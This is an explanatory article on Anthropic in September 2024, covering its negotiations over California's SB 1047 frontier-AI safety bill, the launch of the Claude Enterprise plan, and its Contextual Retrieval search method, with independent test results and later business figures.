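# Anthropic in September 2024: the Claude Enterprise plan, Contextual Retrieval and the veto of SB 1047

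## Anthropic and California's SB 1047 before September 2024

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of large language models and the assistant that runs on them. It earns most of its money from businesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Amazon and Google had invested in it by 2024. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), under which it tests each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and tightens its safeguards as that ability grows.

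In September 2024 Anthropic launched a version of Claude for large organisations and published a method for searching large document collections. Both relate to how much text a model can handle. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. A document longer than the window has to be shortened or reduced to its relevant parts.

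On September 29, 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Anthropic was one of the few companies the bill would have regulated, and over the summer it had tried, with some success, to get it amended.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new data, could also produce a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From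 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model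 had not materially contributed.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to set out the developer's protections, a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records of the tests and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

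Under the bill, outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) or the failure of a critical control.

The bill protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This applied to reports of breaches of the bill and to warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the bill didn't cover the model and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks had the same protection.

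The bill also required cloud providers to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what the customer meant to do with it, and keep records for seven years. This applied to operators of clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for a covered model.

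The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the main civil penalties against developers were available only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million floor. Courts could order a violation stopped or corrected even without such harm or threat. The same was true of a separate Labor Code penalty for breaches of the whistleblower rules that also violated that code. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its SSP, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols.

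The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day, but sources differ on the vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and an early copy of the bill's history had the same figure. The legislature's history now lists 30 to 9, according to the copy in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he had until September 30 to act on it.

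### The July letter

The version of the bill that Anthropic first commented on was stricter than the final version. It would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors and issue guidance. Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and their safety and security protocols would have had to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe.

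On July 23 Anthropic (2024) sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Axios reported on it two days later in *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic said it did not support the bill as it stood, but it endorsed what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier companies should have an SSP, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. It conceded that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk on its own.

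Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, in which the state takes legal action against a developer before any damage has occurred. It argued that this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that best practices in AI safety are still a research question. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the first product launch under the policy still "uncovered many ambiguities". It warned that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily prescribe the wrong things, and companies would then put their effort into complying with them.

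Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to write and publish an SSP, but they could decide its content. Before any harm occurred, the state would enforce little more than the requirements to publish the SSP and be truthful about following it. If a defect in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

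Anthropic compared AI with laptops to explain why developers should be responsible for crimes that others commit with their models. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, it argued, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. AI developers, however, can train a system to refuse destructive tasks and to resist attempts to make it perform them. Anthropic reasoned that developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures against them.

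The comparison is good evidence that the duty exists, but much weaker evidence that the state should wait for a disaster before enforcing it, which was the point in dispute. Liability is also known to deter poorly when the damage exceeds what a company owns. A developer worth $20 billion faces the same ruin from a $20 billion catastrophe as from one twenty times larger, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the events the bill was about. Anthropic's proposal partly addressed this by letting the state intervene against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". But a regulator with no say over the content of safety plans is poorly placed to notice that a risk is imminent.

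Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was harsher, charging that Anthropic's proposal was a procedural move to stop the bill. Sweeping amendments late in a session can send a bill back through committees that have already approved it, giving it more chances to fail. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that provisions outside the bill's core safety measures had caused much of the opposition, that cutting them could broaden support, and that it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made".

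The bill's later history is some evidence against Tegmark's reading. The Appropriations Committee already had the bill when the letter arrived, and it approved an amended version on August 15 by 11 votes to 3. The bill then went to the Assembly floor without returning to the earlier committees. These events don't prove what Anthropic intended. Its promise of support was also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic said it "may or may not support the bill" if legislators adopted only some of its amendments.

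### What Anthropic got

Wiener amended the bill in August in response to industry criticism, but Fortune (2024) reported that he did not concede every point. Anthropic had made six principal requests and nine smaller ones, which are compared with the final text below, starting with the principal ones.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Main penalties need harm or an imminent threat; court orders can enforce the whole bill | Partly met |
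| Make SSP quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Included, as relevant but not conclusive | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division gone; the agency sets thresholds and also audit rules and guidance, with a new board's approval | Partly met |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Dropped | Met |
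| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | Not met |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements about the SSP and failures to follow it | Still covers any breach of developers' duties and any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not met |
| Ask for less precise and reproducible testing plans | SSP needs a testing procedure, not specific tests; test records must still allow replication | Partly met |
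| Make clear that testing may come before the required risk assessment | Exemption for training and reasonable evaluation | Met |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Signed statement replaces certification under penalty of perjury | Met |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from critical harm; delete the catch-all | No such exclusion; catch-all kept | Not met |
| Publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy, instead of filing with the Division | Required, with a copy to the Attorney General | Met |
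| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept in | Not met |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights as a remedy with secure storage | Deletion no longer listed; no secure-storage remedy; courts may order other relief | Partly met |
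| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 72 hours | Not met |

That makes five requests met, five partly met and five not met. Anthropic called the amended bill "halfway" between the original and its own version. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner and critic of the company, counts five requests met, three partly met and one refused.

Anthropic's description is more accurate on the count alone. Some rows are debatable. The requests about the Frontier Model Division and the deletion of weights could both count as met, because the division was removed and the bill no longer listed deletion. But counting these partial successes as met would not change the refusals, since the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower rules are all in the final text. Samin's list of nine requests must omit or merge some of the fifteen, and a total of one refusal is too low.

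Samin has a better case if the requests are weighted by importance. Anthropic's letter centered on the move from prescription to deterrence, and there it got most of what it wanted: the main penalties tied to harm or imminent danger, liability tied to the quality of the SSP, and no Frontier Model Division. The requests it lost were mostly less important. But the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the same August amendments also moved the start of compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026, which Anthropic had not asked for.

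### The August letter

Amodei wrote to Newsom on August 21, a week before the Assembly vote. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) judged the amended bill "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". The next sentence began "However, we are not certain of this", and the letter included no request for the governor to sign the bill.

Anthropic saw three main benefits in the bill. First, it would require every frontier developer to have an SSP and be honest about it. Some companies had none, others had been vague, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. Anthropic called this a major improvement "with very little downside". Second, the bill would deter harm by making clear that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, with their liability depending on the quality of their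 SSPs. Third, it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more capable models. In July Anthropic had used the immaturity of that science as an argument against prescriptive rules, and it now counted it both for and against the bill.

Anthropic's remaining worries were about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency would issue non-binding guidance on SSPs, but it would also write binding rules for the auditors, who would assess compliance with the whole bill, including its vague duty of "reasonable care". The guidance could therefore come to function like regulation. As best Anthropic understood the bill, this would not happen, but it found the wording ambiguous enough to mention. It also called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach". It listed the customer checks, the short reporting deadline and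 the whistleblower rules as problems that legislators had not addressed. It expected all these burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

Anthropic said its work with experts in biodefence and cybersecurity pointed to serious misuse of AI systems "in the coming years – perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". It would have preferred federal action, since the issues partly concern national security, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It also thought that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might start to make sense in as little as two to three years. On these estimates, serious misuse could come before anyone knows enough to write detailed rules against it. Anthropic acknowledged this dilemma and proposed adaptable regulation, which would require companies to have a safety process and give them reasons to make it a good one, without dictating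 what is in it.

Anthropic considered three things essential in any law on frontier models, regardless of what happened to SB 1047. The first was transparency about companies' safety practices, since neither the public nor lawmakers could verify whether developers were following their own plans. The second was incentives stronger than public disapproval to make those plans effective, whether through liability, insurance or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. The third was minimal collateral damage, because burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to regulate catastrophic risk. Anthropic attributed part of the opposition to SB 1047 to this last issue, which it thought the bill's proponents had "underrated" until very late.

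## The Claude Enterprise plan

On September 4, 2024, a week after the Assembly passed SB 1047, Anthropic launched Claude Enterprise, a version of its assistant for large organisations. The copy of the announcement on its website, *Claude for Enterprise* (2024), is dated September 10, but other sources support the earlier date. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic introduces Claude Enterprise plan with double context window, enhanced security* (2024) appeared on September 4, and Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic joins OpenAI in going after business customers*, dated the launch to "yesterday" in a newsletter of September 5. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (2024), which name the Enterprise plan, also took effect on September 4.

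Anthropic already sold a Team plan, which let colleagues share chats and set up "projects", workspaces with shared documents. Enterprise added a larger context window, higher usage limits, a connection to GitHub (a site where many companies keep their source code) and the security controls that IT departments expect. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise a year earlier, and it had 600,000 users by April 2024. Lazzaro judged that the two products were mostly the same and that Anthropic was competing on the length of the context window and the GitHub connection.

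### What worked at launch

Four of the seven main features worked on the first day. Anthropic offered one as a beta and promised two for "the coming weeks".

| Feature | Problem it addresses | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000-token context window | Large sets of documents or code don't fit into one conversation | Available |
| Single sign-on | Separate Claude passwords bypass the company's own login checks | Available |
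| Domain capture | Employees open accounts with their work email that the company can't manage | Available |
| Role-based permissions | Not every user should be able to change settings or manage access | Available |
| GitHub integration | Pasting code into a chat is slow, and the copies go out of date | Beta for early Enterprise customers, wider release planned for later in 2024 |
| Audit logs | After a leak, or for a compliance check, the company needs a record of activity | Promised |
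| Automated account management (SCIM) | Administrators have to add and remove accounts by hand | Promised |

Single sign-on lets employees log in through their company's identity system, which confirms to Claude who they are. The company can require a second login step, and it can lock a departing employee out of all its software at once. With domain capture, once a company has shown that it owns an email domain, anyone who signs up with an address at that domain typically joins the company's workspace.

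SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard format for passing staff changes from the identity system to other software. Single sign-on can keep a former employee out, but the account may still exist and occupy a paid seat. SCIM lets the software close that account automatically. Closing accounts by hand gets harder as a company grows, and with fifty thousand employees it is close to unworkable.

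The lack of audit logs at launch was probably the bigger gap, since a bank or hospital may be unable to adopt software without a record of who used it and how. VentureBeat suggested that the logs might attract organisations with strict data rules, but those organisations would have had to wait for them.

The GitHub integration let engineers sync a whole repository with Claude and ask it to find bugs, plan features or explain the code to new colleagues. SiliconANGLE called this a public beta, though Anthropic had limited it to early Enterprise customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Enterprise Plan with GitHub integration and 500K context window* described it as a challenge to Cursor, a code editor that had gained many of its users because of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic was therefore starting to compete with a company that resold its models. It went further in February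 2025 with Claude Code, an agent that edits and tests code.

### The 500,000-token window

Other Claude plans had a context window of 200,000 tokens at the time, and ChatGPT Enterprise had 128,000, about a quarter of the new limit. With a small window, employees have to decide which documents matter before they ask a question, and they may choose wrongly. A larger window lets them include all the documents and ask questions that depend on several of them, such as whether two contracts contradict each other.

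Anthropic said the 500,000-token context window could hold "hundreds of sales transcripts, dozens of 100+ page documents, or medium-sized codebases". That looks too high. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the window holds roughly 375,000 words, or between seven and twelve 100-page documents at 300 to 500 words a page. Scott White, Anthropic's product lead, gave VentureBeat lower figures: 100 half-hour sales transcripts or 100,000 lines of code. The transcript figure is about right, but the code would fit only if it averaged five tokens a line, which is very short.

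Claude Enterprise's context window was clearly larger than ChatGPT Enterprise's, but it was not the largest on the market. Google had opened a window of two million tokens to developers in June 2024. VentureBeat still placed Claude's window ahead of every publicly available rival, relying on outdated information that Google's million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was in private preview.

A model may also accept a long text without using all of it well. The Decoder warned companies not to rely too heavily on precise processing of large documents, because language models tend to overlook information in the middle and give too much weight to the beginning. The name "lost in the middle" comes from a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when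 the document came first or last. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the worst positions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than it did with no documents.

Later models became very good at finding a planted sentence in a long text, but many tests of this skill are too easy because the question and the sentence share words. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removed the overlap. A model might have to work out which character had been to Dresden from a sentence about someone living beside the Semper Opera House. GPT-4o scored 99.3 percent on short texts but 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens, about a fifteenth of the length Anthropic was advertising. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score at 32,000 tokens.

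These results justify The Decoder's warning for the models of 2024, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. Anthropic's announcement had no accuracy figures for the 500,000-token window, so a careful buyer in 2024 would have had to either run a test like Liu's on its own documents or search them first and give the model only the relevant passages.

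### The promise not to train on customers' content

Anthropic told Enterprise customers, "We do not train Claude on your conversations and content." Companies care about this because a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data. If a model trained on a chat containing a trade secret, the secret could in principle reach a competitor. OpenAI made the same commitment for ChatGPT Enterprise, so the promise was more a requirement for entering the market than an advantage.

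In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms and began to train on the chats of people with Free, Pro and Max accounts unless they opted out. It exempted the Team and Enterprise plans and businesses that use its models through its programming interface (API), so its promise to business customers still held. The change also made domain capture more useful, because Anthropic can now train on an employee's chats about company business on a personal account unless the employee opts out.

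The promise covers only training, and a company can store data without training on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists "data retention issues" with the newer Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. The promise also doesn't keep employees' data private from their employer. The September 2024 terms required customers to tell their staff that the organisation could access and control the data staff put into Claude.

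### Prices and early customers

Anthropic published no price for the plan. A spokesperson told Lazzaro that the price depended on the number of users, the volume of queries and the features a company needed. In *Anthropic Announces Enhanced Claude Enterprise Plan for AI* (2024), ETCentric expected the plan to cost more than the Pro and Team plans, which were $20 and $25 a month.

Since February 2026, organisations have been able to buy the plan online without talking to a salesperson (Anthropic, *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* lists a price of $20 per seat a month, with an annual commitment and at least 20 seats, so the minimum is $4,800 a year. The plan includes single sign-on, SCIM and audit logs.

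That sum covers only access. Customers also pay for usage, at the same rates as software developers. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so having it read 500,000 tokens costs $2 before any discount for repeated text. That is trivial for one question, but it adds up to a large bill when thousands of employees ask questions all day. An AI consultant told the news site Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is second-hand and the client is unnamed, but the worry about costs is common.

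Early customers included GitLab, which makes software for developers, the image-generation company Midjourney, and the consulting firms North Highland and Boston Consulting Group. Caleb Kruse, Midjourney's chief of staff, gave the most specific account of how a customer used Claude, listing summarising research papers, answering questions about notes on user feedback, and revising moderation policies. Taylor McCaslin, a product lead at GitLab, said Claude let staff take on more complex tasks while keeping the company's intellectual property private, but did not name any of the tasks.

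North Highland claimed to have freed "thousands of hours" within months, and Anthropic told VentureBeat that some users had become over 50 percent more productive. Neither company explained how it arrived at its figure. Anthropic also chose which customers to quote, and its announcement described them as users of "Claude for Work", a name that also covered the Team plan. Their praise is decent evidence that companies found Claude useful, but hardly any evidence about the 500,000-token window or the GitHub integration.

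### Anthropic's business since 2024

Anthropic was still small and losing a lot of money when it launched the plan. Its revenue in 2024 was about $400 million, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026), which draws on press reports about a draft of the company's IPO prospectus. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports from the same draft that Anthropic's operating loss that year was $2.98 billion, which means it spent more than eight dollars for every dollar it earned.

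Anthropic's revenue rose to about $4.6 billion in 2025 and, according to Sacra's account of the amended prospectus, to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The operating loss for the nine months was $1.26 billion, under 4 percent of revenue.

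Most of this money comes from organisations. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts their share at 80 percent. The prospectus supports a figure of that size, because customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for 74 percent of revenue, and few individuals spend that much on a chatbot. Anthropic had more than 11,900 such customers in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*. Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that more than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million.

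Existing customers also paid about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. The business still depends heavily on a few accounts. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and the top five supplied about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026.

The Enterprise plan cannot be credited with most of this growth. Subscriptions of every kind, including consumers', made up 21 percent of revenue in those nine months, and the other 79 percent came from usage charges. Some of that usage comes from Enterprise customers, but much of it comes from developers who build Claude into their own products. In 2024 Anthropic sold companies an assistant that answered employees' questions. By 2026 the plan also included Claude Code and other agents, which can use far more tokens on a single task than a person does in a conversation.

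In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI, the rival it was chasing in 2024, in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data reported by Axios. Ramp issues corporate cards, and its data cover only its own clients, who may not be typical. OpenAI remains far ahead among consumers. EMARKETER expected 5.4 percent of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30 percent for ChatGPT.

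## Contextual Retrieval, a method for searching large document collections

On September 19, 2024, Anthropic published Contextual Retrieval, a method that helps searches of large document collections miss fewer relevant passages.

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* begins by saying that developers don't need the method for collections smaller than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, because they can put the whole collection in the prompt. Prompt caching, which Anthropic had introduced a month earlier, made this cheaper. With caching, the provider stores text that many requests share and charges less each time the model rereads it. Anthropic said this could cut costs by up to 90 percent.

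### How ordinary retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant passages in a collection and adding them to the model's prompt. A developer cuts the documents into chunks, usually of a few hundred tokens at most. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the same model turns the question into an embedding, and the system retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it.

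Embeddings cope well with paraphrase but can miss exact strings. If a user of a technical support database searches for "Error code TS-999", an embedding search may return general material on error codes. BM25 ("Best Matching 25"), an older method, ranks chunks by the words they share with the query. The score of a chunk D for a query Q is a sum over the query's words q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k + 1) / [f(q, D) + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / L)]

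Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |D| is the chunk's length and L is the average chunk length. The constants k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. If n of the N chunks contain the word, a common version of IDF is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

Suppose the database has 100,000 chunks, of which 20,000 contain "error" and three contain "TS-999". The IDF is about 1.6 for "error" and 10.3 for "TS-999", so a match on "TS-999" counts more than six times as much as a match on "error". The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition, so in a chunk of average length, ten occurrences of a word score only about twice as much as one.

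Rank fusion merges the results of the two searches. Anthropic's *Enhancing RAG with contextual retrieval* (2024), the worked example that accompanied the post, takes the top 150 chunks from each search. A chunk's score is 0.8 divided by its rank in the embedding search, plus 0.2 divided by its rank in the BM25 search. A chunk that BM25 ranks first and the embedding search misses scores 0.2, the same as one that the embedding search ranks fourth and BM25 misses.

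Many systems then use a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and scores how well they match. Rerankers are too slow to run on a whole collection, so they work on a shortlist. In its main tests, Anthropic gave the reranker 150 chunks and kept the 20 with the highest scores.

### Restoring a chunk's context

Cutting up a document can separate a passage from the information that identifies it. Anthropic's example is a chunk from a financial filing: "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." If a user asks about ACME Corp's revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023, this chunk contains the answer, but it doesn't include the company's name or the date. BM25 has little to match except words like "revenue", and the chunk's embedding resembles those of many other quarterly reports. Even if the search finds the chunk, the model can't tell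 whose revenue grew.

Contextual Retrieval adds context to each chunk before the developer indexes it. The developer gives a language model the whole document and one chunk, and asks it to write a short context that situates the chunk in the document. The developer puts this context, usually 50 to 100 tokens, in front of the chunk and builds both the embeddings and the BM25 index from the combined text. For the ACME chunk, the context gives the company, the quarter and the previous quarter's revenue of $314 million. Anthropic had also tried adding generic document summaries to chunks, with very limited gains.

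### What it cost

The model has to reread the whole document for every chunk, which would be expensive without caching. With caching, Anthropic calculated a one-time cost of $1.02 per million document tokens, assuming 8,000-token documents, 800-token chunks, 50-token instructions and 100-token contexts.

Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. Writing to the cache cost $0.30 per million tokens, and reading from it cost $0.03. These prices give Anthropic's figure if each document is written to the cache once and the model reads it ten times, once per chunk.

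| Step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write documents to the cache | 1,000,000 | $0.30 | $0.300 |
| Read them from the cache | 10,000,000 | $0.03 | $0.300 |
| Read chunks and instructions | 1,062,500 | $0.25 | $0.266 |
| Write the contexts | 125,000 | $1.25 | $0.156 |
| Total | | | $1.022 |

Without caching, the total would be $2.92. Longer documents cost more per token because they have more chunks, and the model reads the whole document for each chunk. At 100,000 tokens per document, the same calculation gives $4.47 with caching and $31.67 without.

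Anthropic wrongly claimed that prompt caching made the method "uniquely possible at low cost with Claude." Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, admired the use of caching but noted that the technique should work with any embedding model and any language model.

Rival companies' models were also cheap enough for the job. The Chinese company DeepSeek had introduced caching in early August 2024, and at its prices the job would have cost less than 50 cents. Google offered caching for its Gemini models, but only for texts of at least 32,768 tokens, which ruled out Anthropic's 8,000-token documents. But after a price cut that August, Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, so the job would have cost about 87 cents without caching.

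### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tested the method on codebases, fiction and scientific papers, using several embedding models. It measured the retrieval failure rate, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 chunks. The main figures are averages across these domains for Gemini Text 004, the best-performing embedding model.

Plain embeddings had a failure rate of 5.7 percent. Adding context to the embeddings reduced it to 3.7 percent, adding a BM25 index with the same context reduced it to 2.9 percent, and adding reranking reduced it to 1.9 percent. Anthropic advertised these as reductions of 35, 49 and 67 percent. Only the 35 percent figure isolates the effect of context, because the other two include the benefits of BM25 and reranking, which also improve ordinary RAG.

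A rerun of Anthropic's codebase test gives the missing comparison. Huang, in *Anthropic Embeddings vs Open-Source Rerank Alternatives*, ran each search with and without context on the same 248 questions and 737 chunks. Huang's company, Denser, sells retrieval software, but the baseline for embeddings matches Anthropic's. Converted to failure rates, the results are:

| Search method | Without context | With context | Reduction |
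|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 29.5% | 10.7% | 64% |
| Embeddings | 9.9% | 5.5% | 44% |
| Both, with reranking | 5.9% | 3.9% | 33% |

BM25 and reranking lower the failure rate from 9.9 to 5.9 percent without any context, and adding context lowers it to 3.9 percent. A company that already uses both could expect context to remove about a third of its remaining failures, if its documents resemble these codebases. That estimate is rough, because the last drop represents only about five questions.

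The choice of questions also affects the results. One sample question in Anthropic's *Contextual Retrieval Appendix II* asks for the initials of a man who offered to help Detective Inspector Lestrade gain custody of his sons in exchange for information on Sherlock Holmes. The correct chunk contains the initials but doesn't mention custody, while the generated context does. The question's writer evidently knew more of the story than the chunk reveals, and added context helps most with such questions.

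Anthropic also wrote that better retrieval "directly translates to better performance in downstream tasks", but the post has no figures on answer accuracy. Independent tests have found little effect on answers. *Reconstructing Context* (Merola and Singh, 2025) found no notable difference, although its question-answering test used short passages that had little context to restore. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) found that answers about scientific papers were almost equally good under nearly every indexing method. A small model wrote those answers, so the test might have missed improvements that a better model could have made.

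### Independent tests of retrieval

Added context helps most when chunks are hard to identify on their own. In *ConTra*, Hou and Chen (2026) used Anthropic's prompt with an open nine-billion-parameter model. They measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant chunks near the top of the first ten results. All scores below are after reranking.

Contexts raised the score from 0.648 to 0.828 on ConTEB, a benchmark that emphasises questions that require a chunk's document context. On a broader benchmark that Hou and Chen built from more realistic collections, the overall score rose only from 0.637 to 0.663. The score for company filings, the setting of the ACME example, rose far more, from 0.339 to 0.494. The score for passages that were already self-contained fell from 0.721 to 0.703.

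Anthropic's contexts may also be longer than necessary. Hou and Chen trained small models to write contexts of about 16 tokens, and their two-billion-parameter version beat the larger model that used Anthropic's prompt. When they trained a four-billion-parameter model without the penalty for length, its contexts grew from 18 to 239 tokens and its ConTEB score fell from 0.847 to 0.708. The long contexts repeated the same background for neighbouring chunks, which made the chunks harder to tell apart.

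Late chunking preserves context with less computation. It runs the whole document through the embedding model before splitting it into chunks, then averages the model's output over each chunk. Each embedding therefore reflects the surrounding text without a language model having to write a description of the context. Merola and Singh reported an nDCG@10 of 0.308 for Contextual Retrieval and 0.294 for late chunking, on a sample of only 50 questions. But their Contextual Retrieval system also used BM25 and a reranker. With added context alone, it scored 0.295, almost the same as late chunking.

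A reranker can also use written context, an advantage this comparison doesn't capture. In Hou and Chen's ConTEB tests, a specialised embedding model that encoded the surrounding document scored 0.821 before reranking, compared with 0.738 for Anthropic's prompt. After reranking, the specialised model dropped to 0.731 because the reranker received only the bare chunks, while Anthropic's method rose to 0.828. Late chunking has the same weakness, and Mangla found that it reduced the share of evidence retrieved from scientific papers by 11.4 percentage points.

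A stronger alternative is to use the document's own structure, which is free if the headings are already marked. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compared several ways of indexing research papers, using a variant of nDCG@10. Fixed-size chunks scored 0.098, and adding Anthropic-style contexts raised that to 0.114. Splitting the papers at section boundaries scored 0.117 with no added text, and putting the section headings in front of each chunk raised that to 0.125. These differences are small, but the methods ranked in the same order on Wikipedia articles.

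Mangla combined the two approaches by adding contexts to chunks that already followed section boundaries. With an ordinary mix of BM25 and embeddings, contexts helped retrieve about 3.4 percentage points more of the evidence than headings did, but the advantage almost disappeared with a reranker. Mangla therefore advises developers to spend money on a better embedding model or a reranker first.

That advice is sensible for searching within a document, but Mangla's system searched one paper at a time, so it never had to work out which of many similar documents a chunk came from. That is the problem in the ACME example, and the case for written context is stronger in a large archive of filings or contracts. *chATLAS* (2026) reports that, at the ATLAS particle physics experiment, adding context improved searches of the most difficult documentation more than fine-tuning the embedding model did.

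### Longer windows and agents that search

Context windows have grown since 2024, so more collections now fit in a prompt. The programming blog AkitaOnRails argued in *Is RAG Dead?* (2026) that long windows and simple text search had ended the need for a vector database, the store of embeddings that most RAG systems depend on. That is often right for a few reports or a small codebase. But the 84 company filings in Hou and Chen's test come to roughly ten million tokens, far too many for a million-token window. Models also don't always use long inputs reliably.

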